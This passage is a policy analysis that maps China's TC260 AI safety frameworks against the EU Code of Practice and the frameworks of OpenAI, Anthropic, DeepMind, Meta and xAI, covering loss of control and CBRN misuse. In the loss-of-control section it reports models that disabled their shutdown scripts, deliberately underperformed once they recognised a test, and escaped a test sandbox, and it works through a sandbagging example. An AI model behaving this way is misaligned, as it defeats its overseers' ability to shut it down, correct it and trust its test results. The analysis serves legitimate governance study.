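| **xAI** | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

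"Misaligned" means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

The headings in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* match the Code's exactly, and much of the wording on cyber offence and CBRN is the same. This is because OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements in the EU and California. It is also the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires.

OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. That document may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer framework. The newer framework is the better starting point for understanding how OpenAI answers European regulators, but studying the company's own priorities requires both.

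Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber category, but this doesn't show that Anthropic ignores the risk. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has to assess both cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It says it will use other documents where the law requires more than the policy covers, and it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025.

DeepMind's current version combines machine-learning research and misalignment in one category, the closest it has to a "loss of control" heading. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes this as a merger of two domains. DeepMind's reason for combining them is that a model able to speed up AI research could worsen misalignment, misuse and wider social risks.

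DeepMind's merged category has two kinds of threshold. A model reaches the "tracked" level when it can understand its situation and get round basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it might significantly undermine human control. The higher "critical" levels concern how far AI speeds up or automates AI research, so a model could be good at evading oversight without reaching one. The tracked level is therefore the closer match to the EU's loss of control category.

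### Disagreement over which risks need thresholds

The five developers agree most on chemical and biological weapons. Four have thresholds for them, and xAI includes them under malicious use.

The developers differ most clearly on harmful manipulation. DeepMind has a critical level for it but calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially. OpenAI names the risk but publishes no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for it, although the company says its usage rules and research on social effects address risks outside the policy.

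OpenAI's choice is hard to reconcile with the Code, whose signatories commit to measurable capability tiers for all four specified risks. The full framework OpenAI gives the AI Office might contain tiers missing from the public summary. But in that summary OpenAI describes its whole approach to manipulation as exploratory, so anyone comparing the categories can't assume those tiers exist.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy does not. Anthropic and DeepMind have separate thresholds for automated AI research, while OpenAI includes self-improvement under loss of control. OpenAI says its other loss-of-control tiers are still exploratory.

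xAI moved away from thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that a draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds but that the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose cyber abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

Some companies also commit to less than others when a model reaches a threshold. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. DeepMind, by contrast, requires an internal body to judge the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold.

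Because of these differences, comparing a Chinese category with "the Western category" is unreliable, and a mapping has to name the developer and the document. For example, a Chinese entry on cyberattacks has a counterpart with thresholds at OpenAI but none in Anthropic's policy. Thresholds can also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, three months after rewriting the whole policy.

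### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Each of these four areas counted for a quarter of the total score.

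A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and 100% if it described the practice to the highest standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
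|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| **OpenAI** | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| **Meta** | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| **xAI** | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| **Median of all 12** | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| **Best practice of any company on every criterion** | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last row shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which helps in judging whether the standard was impossibly high. But the researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so a score of 34% isn't comparable to a failing exam grade.

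The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could also get credit for a threshold that is far too high to be useful. Small differences in rank mean little. Meta finished one point ahead of DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework.

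Some of the texts have since changed. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and came out before DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The scores are better evidence of how the industry wrote its first generation of frameworks than of what these three companies promise now.

Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they had left others out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as whether the harm would be severe and whether AI would add something new, but did not explain how the excluded risks failed those criteria. Cohere said it left out radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks because it considered the research on them immature.

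The companies scored lowest on having a process to discover new areas of risk, with all 12 between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks". None of them described a deliberate search for kinds of harm not already on its list.

Short Western lists are hard to interpret. A company may name only four risks because it studied many others and ruled them out, or because it never studied them. If a risk in China's framework is missing from a developer's, that is weak evidence that the developer considers it unimportant.

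DeepMind's version 3.1 goes a little further than the study's general description of frameworks. Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks, using internal lists and outside research, and continues to assess whether to add new areas. It also plans to review the framework at least once a year. It does not say which tests or signs would lead it to add a fifth area to the current four.

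## Matching loss of control

The first version of the Chinese framework lists AI escaping human control last among its 26 risks. TC260 put it under ethics, in entry 3.2.4(c), and described it as a future possibility in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to "seize control from humans". By 2026, TC260 was also describing models that had refused to shut down. The framework now treats loss of control as both a distant catastrophe and a defect in existing models, and the two have different counterparts in the EU's Code of Practice and in developers' frameworks.

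### From a future danger to a present defect

TC260 worded the 1.0 entry more cautiously in Chinese than in English. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 wrote that such a future could not be ruled out, while the official English version reads "there is a risk". TC260's first countermeasure for the ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs, which might reduce discrimination but would do little to stop a system from copying itself. Its second, emergency controls for AI in key sectors, is more relevant to loss of control.

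In 2.0, TC260 moved the entry to the new derivative family and rewrote it. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, prints the text in Chinese and English under the English heading "Emergence of AI self-awareness and loss of human control". The main addition is a possible trigger, a sudden and unexpected leap in AI's intelligence. The steps that follow are the same as in 1.0.

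The Chinese and English texts differ on the role of self-awareness. In the Chinese, it is one item in a series, between self-replication and the search for power. The English text starts a new sentence after it, "This could drive AI to seek external power", so self-awareness looks like part of the cause. The translation Jiang gives in China Daily keeps the series. Someone who reads only the English text with the sentence break could conclude that the entry excludes a power-seeking system without self-awareness. The Chinese text does not specify whether self-awareness is required, so a mapping should leave that open.

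TC260 also added a principle on preventing loss of control, which commits it to guarding against risks that could threaten humanity's survival. A new appendix, which Sheehan and Singer quote, calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 suggested emergency stops for extreme situations, which it called "circuit breakers and one-click control". It also wanted developers to test regularly whether a model might get out of control.

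In 3.0, TC260 kept escape from human control among the derivative risks, but it added entry 2.1.1(d) to the inherent ones, on models whose behaviour departs from expectations. To finish a task, TC260 warns, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safety protections. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Box 1, just below the entry, describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

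- A few models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and kept working by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- A few recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores, and intruded into real systems outside.

To behave this way, a model needs only a task that it can finish more easily by getting round the people in charge. It does not need self-awareness, a leap in intelligence or a wish for power. TC260 says that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust. It also weakens the emergency stops in Framework 2.0, because a one-click stop is useless if the model can edit the shutdown program.

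The principle on loss of control also changed, and its first example in version 3.0 is agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The opening principle, on ensuring safety, now includes human survival, whereas version 1.0 listed only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

The usual Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), appears in neither entry 2.1.1(d) nor Box 1. It does appear in an entry on groups of robots, where it refers to a single machine going wrong in a warehouse or a drone fleet. Searching the Chinese text for the word would therefore miss the passages on models that resist shutdown.

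In the preface to 3.0, TC260 warns about self-improving AI, saying that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development. Before 3.0 came out, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

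The distant scenario appears in the text, but how much weight Chinese officials give it is less certain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had put AI safety much higher on its agenda but hadn't made up its mind about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers as seeing AI largely as powerful but governable. These accounts are compatible, since officials can plan for a danger that they think is remote.

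### Comparison with the EU definition

The Code defines loss of control as people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources of this risk: misalignment with human intentions or values, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and AI that creates or improves other AI on its own.

| Element | Chinese framework | EU Code | Agreement |
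|---|---|---|---|
| **Resisting shutdown** | Box 1 of 3.0 | In the definition itself | Close |
| **Deception** | 2.1.1(d) and Box 1 of 3.0 | A source of the risk | Close |
| **Self-replication** | The entries in 1.0 and 2.0 | A source of the risk | Close |
| **Gaining power or resources** | 1.0 and 2.0; also 2.1.1(d) of 3.0, for permissions and resources taken without authorisation | Power-seeking is a source of the risk | Close |
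| **Resisting correction** | 2.1.1(d) of 3.0, as refusing a user's instructions | Loss of the ability to modify the model; resistance to new goals | Partial |
| **Self-awareness** | The entries in 1.0 and 2.0 | Self-reasoning | Partial |
| **Sudden leap in intelligence** | The entry in 2.0 | Not in the definition; self-improvement is the nearest source | Weak |
| **AI that improves AI** | Preface to 3.0 | A source of the risk | Same concern, but only the Code makes it part of a risk category |

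The Chinese term for self-awareness, *ziwo yishi* (自我意识), suggests a mind that is conscious of itself, which no accepted test could show in a model. Self-reasoning in the Code is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether someone is testing it. A developer can measure this ability by mixing tests with ordinary work and checking whether the model can tell them apart. In Box 1, TC260 describes this ability and doesn't mention self-awareness, so this part of 3.0 is much closer to the Code than the scenario in 2.0 is.

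The Code and 3.0 match only partly on correction. A model might follow every daily instruction and shut down when asked, but pretend during retraining to have adopted new goals so that its developer won't change its old ones. The developer can direct it and switch it off but can't reliably modify it, which is enough to count as loss of control under the Code. Under 3.0 the same behaviour might count as deceiving evaluators, but TC260 doesn't mention retraining in the entry.

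The loss-of-control entry in Framework 2.0 is narrower than the EU category. Both clearly cover an AI that competes with humanity for control, but the Code also covers models that are hard to correct even if they don't seek control.

Entry 2.1.1(d) in 3.0 partly overlaps with the EU category. If an AI office assistant gives itself access to a colleague's folder to finish a report, and an administrator reverses the change within minutes, the behaviour fits 2.1.1(d). It is far too small to be a systemic risk, though a signatory of the Code might record it as a warning sign. If a company lets its models design their successors until nobody understands the results well enough to correct them, that fits the Code's definition, but it doesn't fit 2.1.1(d) if no model breaks a rule or exceeds its authority.

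A mapping therefore needs two lines for China, one for the derivative risk and one for the inherent risk. The derivative risk is a scenario that no one has seen, while the inherent risk is a list of things that models have reportedly done.

### Misalignment and automated AI research

Entry 2.1.1(d) has a good counterpart in Western developers' categories for misalignment but almost none in their categories for automated AI research.

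Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment has become firmer. In the 2025 version of its framework, the company looked for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to work out which intermediate steps serve its goal, at the level where it could undermine human control. It called its misalignment levels exploratory and set no criteria for how much risk it would accept. Version 3.1 has a tracked level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Stealth resembles the concealment in Box 1, and situational awareness resembles a model recognising that it is being tested.

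The remaining difference is that DeepMind's level concerns what a model can do, while 2.1.1(d) concerns what it does. A model that could deceive its supervisors but never has might reach DeepMind's level, though a Chinese assessor would have no incident to record. A weak model that tries to disable its shutdown script and fails would be an obvious case for 2.1.1(d), yet it might be well below DeepMind's level. An assessment made for one framework should therefore report both ability and behaviour if it is to be reused for the other.

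DeepMind's threshold is also imprecise. The analysis in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and says it isn't clear which tests would show that a model has reached the threshold. An assessor might therefore have to rely on judgement as much under DeepMind's framework as under TC260's.

Anthropic's nearest category to loss of control is misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so the model's access and responsibilities matter as well as its conduct. The office assistant with the borrowed folder would fit this category poorly, but the same behaviour in a model that helps run Anthropic's own research would fit much better.

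China and the West differ more on automated research, because a model can reach DeepMind's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold while doing exactly what its developer asked. If a model doubled the pace of a company's research, the company would have to compare that increase with its thresholds. The result would support the warning in 3.0's preface, but 2.1.1(d) would cover it only if the model had also misbehaved.

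These thresholds also affect when a company has to act. Flynn and colleagues announced that DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Most reviews come before a public release, but a model can improve other models without leaving the company. A mapping based only on products available to customers would omit this part of the Western category.

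### Definitions from Tsinghua and Apollo

The 2.0 entry describes a scenario, and Chinese writers had no agreed definition to put beside it. The Tsinghua CISS glossary, by the law professor Li Qiang, found none for AI in the Chinese literature at the end of 2025. Li started from the general meaning of control, which is keeping something within bounds, and treated loss of control as its opposite. He then proposed that people have lost control of an AI system if either of two conditions holds:

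1. The system fails to operate in accordance with the objectives that people intended.
2. People can't effectively oversee the system or intervene in its operation.

The second condition is close to the Code. The first is far broader, because it could include a translation app that keeps mistaking one language for another, even though its owner can switch it off at any time. Li's definition would make the Chinese term broader than the EU category, whereas TC260's own entry in 2.0 is narrower. Anyone who cites "the Chinese definition of loss of control" in a mapping should specify whose definition it is, because Li's is an academic proposal that TC260 hasn't adopted.

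Li also suggests that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. Lawyers use them to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. A state has overall control if it pays or equips the group and also organises or coordinates the group's operations. It has effective control only if it ordered the particular acts in question.

The analogy is useful for agents, which choose their own steps. A company that sets an agent's task, tools and permissions would probably have overall control, but it would rarely have effective control, because nobody orders each action. If a lack of effective control counted as loss of control, every useful agent would be out of control from the start. The effective control test is better suited to deciding who is responsible for an act than whether the company could have stopped it.

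The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, updated its AI safety benchmark in February 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the new part on frontier safety lists self-awareness, deception and loss of control as separate items. In the Code, deception is one of the sources of loss of control. A good loss-of-control result on the Chinese benchmark would therefore cover only part of what the Code includes under loss of control, unless the developer also supplied the result for deception.

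Western usage is no more settled. For Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour compared existing definitions and found that some included failures already happening, while others applied only to far more advanced AI. Its researchers then reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared these by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it starts. The scenarios fell into three groups:

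- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic damage that US agencies use to mark a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though not impossible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

On this scale, the first two kinds of incident in Box 1 would be deviations at most, and the classification of the third would depend on what the model did in the outside system. The threat to humanity's survival in the 2.0 principle could count as strict loss of control. The Code's category would start well above the smallest deviations, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

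The scenario in versions 1.0 and 2.0 falls into a gap near the severe end of Apollo's taxonomy, which its researchers call approximate. If AI permanently took control from humanity but left people alive, the event wouldn't count as bounded, because nobody could contain it, or as strict, because humanity wouldn't be extinct.

Apollo's scale grades outcomes, so it can't replace a comparison of mechanisms. Apollo's researchers accept that a serious loss of control could begin with a malfunction as well as with misalignment. This is closer to the broad Chinese use of *shikong*, which includes a faulty robot, than to developers' categories for misaligned AI. Two risks with the same degree of harm could therefore need different tests.

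### Whose control

Sheehan and Singer write that one of the Communist Party's fears is AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control". Some readers might go further and take "human control" in Chinese texts to include state control. If they are right, the Chinese category matches the EU one less closely than the wording suggests, because a model could obey people perfectly and still be "out of control" in the Chinese government's view.

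The argument is that a party that claims authority over every institution can't accept a powerful technology outside that authority. There is evidence for the motive. Sheehan and Singer point out that the desire to control politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. In version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 committed to safeguarding national sovereignty and listed ideological security among the things that AI content could threaten. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI notes that an official's essay on risks from new technology used the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable", which it takes as a sign of concern about loss of control. But the slogan applies to technology in general, and "controllable" in Chinese technology policy has often meant not depending on foreign suppliers, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

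The wording of the loss-of-control texts supports a simpler reading. In 1.0 and 2.0, AI competes for control with humans, not with the government. In Box 1, the model ignores a user's shutdown order. According to The Straits Times, guidelines on AI agents issued by China's cyberspace regulator and other bodies in May 2026 say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and the last principle in 3.0 uses nearly the same phrase. None of these texts requires that an official be able to shut the AI down.

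An example can help distinguish the two readings. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a political satire that Chinese law forbids, and the chatbot writes it. The user is in control of the chatbot, but the state isn't. TC260 would treat this as a content problem, or as an injection attack if the user had tricked the chatbot past its safeguards, and neither falls under loss of control. If TC260 meant loss of state control, this should be a clear example of it.

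Entry 2.1.1(d) counts refusing a user's instructions as a defect, but TC260 also wants models to refuse requests for illegal output, so Chinese law sets many of the limits on users' authority. Western developers also train models to refuse some requests, but the forbidden subjects differ. Two assessors could therefore agree that a model must obey its user and still disagree about whether a particular refusal was a defect.

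So Sheehan and Singer may well be right about why the party cares, and they use "therefore" to claim only that the party loses control when everyone does. For matching categories, "human control" in the Chinese texts can be read in its ordinary sense.

The texts leave unclear which humans should prevail when they disagree. The Code refers to people in general and places the duties on the company that provides the model. The Chinese agent guidelines give users the final decision but also require developers to be able to intervene and block improper behaviour. If a user wants a trading agent to continue and its developer wants to stop it, both can cite the guidelines. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person approving has too little information. Apollo's researchers warn that advanced systems might manipulate users into granting them more access. People would then be losing control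 even though a human had made the final decision.

### Worked example: a model that underperforms on purpose

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can do AI research by itself. The model completes 30 of 100 tasks, then completes 70 when the testers disguise similar tasks as ordinary work. Its written reasoning on the first set includes statements that this is a test and that a high score might lead to restrictions. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

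The five facts about the case are fairly clear. The model is the cause, and it lowered its score deliberately, without anyone asking it to. It did this by recognising a test and hiding an ability. The immediate harm is a misleading result, and the problem appeared before release.

| Scheme | How to code the case |
|---|---|
| **Framework 1.0** | No good match in 3.2.4(c), which doesn't mention hiding abilities |
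| **Framework 2.0** | Not enough for the entry on self-awareness and loss of human control; relevant to the regular tests that TC260 asks developers to run |
| **Framework 3.0** | Inherent risk, entry 2.1.1(d); Box 1 describes almost the same behaviour |
| **EU Code** | Deception and self-reasoning, as sources of loss of control |
| **Google DeepMind 3.1** | Evidence for the stealth and situational awareness level; the score of 70 also matters for the AI research levels |
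| **OpenAI** | Loss of control, in an area where the tiers are exploratory; the score of 70 matters for self-improvement |
| **Anthropic 3.4** | Misaligned AI, if the model would work in a high-stakes setting; the score of 70 matters for automated research |
| **Li's definition** | Loss of control under the first condition, and perhaps under the second |
| **Apollo's scale** | A deviation at most, since the test caused no wider harm |

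As with hallucination, the developer could record the case as a risk in its own right under 3.0 but only as a source of risk under the Code. The developer would still have to work out whether this model could escape correction with the access it will have after release.

The case also affects categories unrelated to loss of control. If the model held back on research tasks, it may have held back on tests of chemistry or hacking too. The Code requires testers to use methods that reduce the risk that a model will deceive them, and gives sandbagging as an example of such deception. Even the score of 70 is only a minimum, because the model might have recognised some of the disguised tasks.

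Small changes to the facts would change the coding. If an engineer had told the model to do badly so that the company could avoid extra safeguards, the scores could be identical, but this would be deception by the company, not loss of control, because the model would have been following instructions. If the instructions for the first test were confusing, the low score would be a measurement error. The gap between 30 and 70 is consistent with any of these explanations, so the developer needs to keep the model's reasoning and the exact instructions along with the scores.

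## Matching chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse

TC260, the EU and all five Western developers list weapons that could kill people on a large scale, but they don't all list the same weapons, so this category is harder to match than it looks. They also ask different questions about a model, and a developer can have a reassuring answer to one and a worrying answer to another.

### From missing skill to escaped knowledge

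In entry 3.2.2(c) of Framework 1.0, on dual-use items and technologies, TC260 warns that AI could threaten national, economic and public health security by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The entry also covers cyber weapons, which a mapping should place under cyber risk.

In version 2.0, TC260 shifted the emphasis to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons, as quoted by Sheehan and Singer. In the longer passage quoted by Jiang, TC260 explains that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which include basic knowledge about such weapons, and that many models can also look up outside documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation). TC260 fears that extremist groups and terrorists could acquire weapons knowledge this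 way, which would weaken existing arms controls.

"Control" in this entry is used as in arms control, where governments keep dangerous materials and know-how from those who might misuse them. The entry can therefore apply even when the model follows its instructions fully.

The two versions also describe different people. A trained chemist who joins a terrorist group is not the non-expert described in 1.0, and fits the 2.0 entry better. A reckless hobbyist with no political aims fits 1.0 better. Neither version mentions a government's own weapons programme, although 1.0 covers any "improper use or abuse", which is loose enough to include one.

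Version 3.0 renumbered the framework, so 3.2.2(c) no longer refers to a risk entry. Anyone updating an older mapping should check the application risks in section 2.2 before carrying over the wording of 2.0. The inherent risks in 3.0 also include a relevant entry, 2.1.3(e), on improper data processing. In it, TC260 warns that knowledge from the training data stays hidden in a model's parameters, and that prompting or an attack may extract sensitive information. The entry is about leaks of data and personal information, but the same methods could extract weapons knowledge. TC260 also added a commitment to study internationally agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks, though the commitment doesn't name any weapons.

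### Which weapons each list covers

The EU's Code defines the harm most broadly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers making an attack worse as well as easier, so it includes a model that helps an expert make a known weapon deadlier. The example in version 1.0 of China's framework, which concerns non-experts, does not cover that case.

| Text | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | Radiological | Missiles |
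|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0** | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| **EU Code** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named in the CBRN risk |
| **OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) and Google DeepMind 3.1** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named in the heading |
| **Anthropic 3.4** | Yes | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| **Meta** | Yes | Not a listed domain | Not a listed domain | Not a listed domain |

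The Meta row uses the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is newer than the July 2025 framework described earlier. The newer framework adds loss of control, but its weapons domain still covers only chemical and biological weapons.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. An official might read "nuclear" in the Chinese text broadly enough to include one, but a mapping shouldn't rely on that reading. Conversely, if a group used a model to build a missile with an ordinary explosive warhead, this would clearly fall under the Chinese entry but outside the Code's definition of CBRN risk. However, the Code mentions other weapons among the model capabilities that could be a source of systemic risk, so a signatory might still have to consider missiles when searching for further risks.

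The match between the Chinese entry and the EU category is "overlapping" because each covers events that the other leaves out. They overlap mostly on chemical and biological weapons, which every developer in the table covers.

TC260 doesn't explain why it included missiles, but the grouping is familiar from arms control. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Drafters who started from non-proliferation rules would naturally include missiles, while a company concerned with what its chatbot might teach someone would probably think of biology first.

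The framework's list of weapons is TC260's. Other Chinese texts cover different risks, so other Chinese bodies don't necessarily share that list. Concordia AI reports that China's official arms control white paper discusses AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way AI might contribute to CBRN misuse. Concordia AI also describes an expert report for the World Internet Conference that names CBRN weapons and missiles. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, China's AI regulator flagged risks from AI in biology.

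Narrow Western lists have drawn criticism too. An article in TIME argues that companies pay too much attention to a lone terrorist with a virus and too little to organised groups and states. It adds that making a chemical weapon or an explosive involves different steps from making a pandemic virus, so tests on viruses reveal little about the risks from other weapons. If that is right, a developer's good results on biology are weak evidence about the nuclear and missile parts of the Chinese entry.

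### Access to knowledge and "uplift"

In version 2.0, TC260 is concerned with whether dangerous knowledge can reach the wrong people. Western developers usually assess "uplift", meaning how much more a particular kind of person can do with a model than without it. Version 1.0, which referred to lowering the skill that non-experts need, was closer to the uplift approach than 2.0 is.

Testers can measure uplift by running a trial. They recruit volunteers with a defined level of training and give them a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for misuse. Some volunteers use only the internet, and others also use the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

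The two questions can have opposite answers, as an invented example shows. For each model, 50 volunteers work with only the internet, and another 50 work with the internet and the model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons-related material in the training data** | Included | Removed |
| **Factual questions about banned weapons** | Answers most | Answers almost none |
| **Volunteers who finish with the internet alone** | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
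| **Volunteers who finish with the model as well** | 11 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| **Has the model kept dangerous knowledge in?** | No | Yes |
| **Does it give beginners much uplift?** | No | Yes |

Model A repeats weapons facts that a determined reader could find in a library, so it adds almost nothing to what the volunteers can do. Model B has very little information about weapons, but it can guide users through nearly any technical project by planning the work, pointing out mistakes and explaining what to try next. A Chinese assessor who looked only for weapons knowledge would worry about model A, while a Western assessor who looked only at uplift would worry about model B.

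The contrast is only partial, because the 2.0 entry mentions "capabilities" as well as knowledge, so an assessor could reasonably test for both. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua University report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also start from the point that AI is changing how people gain both technical ability and expertise. But TC260 doesn't specify how much extra ability would be too much, or for whom.

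Uplift tests have a weakness too, because their results depend on what the model is compared with. If the control group can use last year's chatbots, a new model may add little even though both groups have become quite capable. Each company could then truthfully report a small increase while the total danger kept growing. OpenAI dealt with this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework by comparing a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. A knowledge test doesn't have this problem because it only checks whether the model gives the answer.

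It also matters who takes part in a trial. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel types of chemical and biological weapons. A beginner might need help with every step of a known method, while only a skilled team could do much with an idea for a new one. A trial with beginners would therefore be much better evidence about known weapons than about novel ones. It would also be a poor guide to the extremist groups in the 2.0 entry, which may include trained scientists.

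A test result obtained under one set of risk categories can be reused under another only if the details of the test are reported with it. For an uplift score, these details are the users' training, the tools available to the control group and the type of weapon. For a knowledge test, they include whether the model could search outside documents, because TC260 treats retrieval as part of the risk.

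### Two approaches to prevention

TC260's main remedies follow the same idea of keeping knowledge from people who might misuse it. Under countermeasure 4.1.2(c) in 1.0, developers should exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, and TC260 kept that wording in 2.0. Under countermeasure 4.2.2(b), the end use of AI systems should be easier to trace, so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction.

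Version 1.0 lists end-use tracing under the measures for application risks, the category that includes the weapons entry, but it lists data exclusion under the measures for inherent risks. A reader who checks only the measures for application risks will miss data exclusion.

End-use tracing resembles export control, under which a firm selling a chemical with both civilian and military uses may have to find out who the buyer is and how they intend to use it. TC260 refers to export controls directly in countermeasure 4.1.2(f), which says that models and algorithms supplied abroad should comply with them.

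Most of Western developers' special precautions depend on test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies and finds capability thresholds throughout, including for help with biological weapons. Developers promise stronger protection against model theft and stronger safeguards against misuse when a model nears a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework has a section on each. The misuse safeguards might include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or limiting some functions to customers whose identity the company has checked.

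| | Chinese measures | Western threshold approach |
|---|---|---|
| **When it starts** | Data exclusion before training; tracing during use | When tests show that a model is near a threshold |
| **Which models** | Any model | Models with enough ability |
| **What the developer needs to know** | Which data is sensitive; who is using the system and for what | How much the model helps a given user |
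| **Main weakness** | Knowledge can return from outside; tracing needs access to users | Tests can miss an ability; safeguards can fail |

The Code also lists filtering of training data among its examples of safety measures, so a Western company may do what TC260 recommends. TC260 recommends data exclusion for every model, whereas a signatory of the Code can choose other measures if they are adequate for the risk.

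The threshold approach has the advantage that a small model for translating menus doesn't need the same precautions as a system that can plan laboratory work. But it depends on companies testing well and keeping their promises, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for risk treatment suggest that many of those promises are weak.

### Open-weight models

End-use tracing is very hard for open-weight models because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biosecurity policy, Sophie points out that there is then no online service to monitor and no company to refuse a request. She also notes that the best open-weight models are Chinese. TC260's tracing measure is therefore weakest for a kind of model that Chinese developers are especially known for.

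Open weights weaken the usual Western safeguards too. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on policy for these models, warns that a released model can't be contained and that others can retrain it to get round its safeguards. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once the developer has published them. TC260 recognises part of the problem in version 3.0 of its framework, which notes that nobody can repair every copy of an open-source model at once.

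A Chinese developer with an online service could offer evidence such as usage records, refusals and test results under both approaches. If it also released the model as a download, its usage records would cover only customers of the online service. An assessor should treat the two releases of the same model as separate cases.

China's new AI export controls may do little to change this. Concordia AI described them in its newsletter in October 2026 as "not the end of open weight".

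### Does excluding the data work?

The case for data exclusion is strongest for models that people can download. Users can remove a model's refusals or filters, but to add knowledge it never learned, they have to find that knowledge elsewhere and train the model on it.

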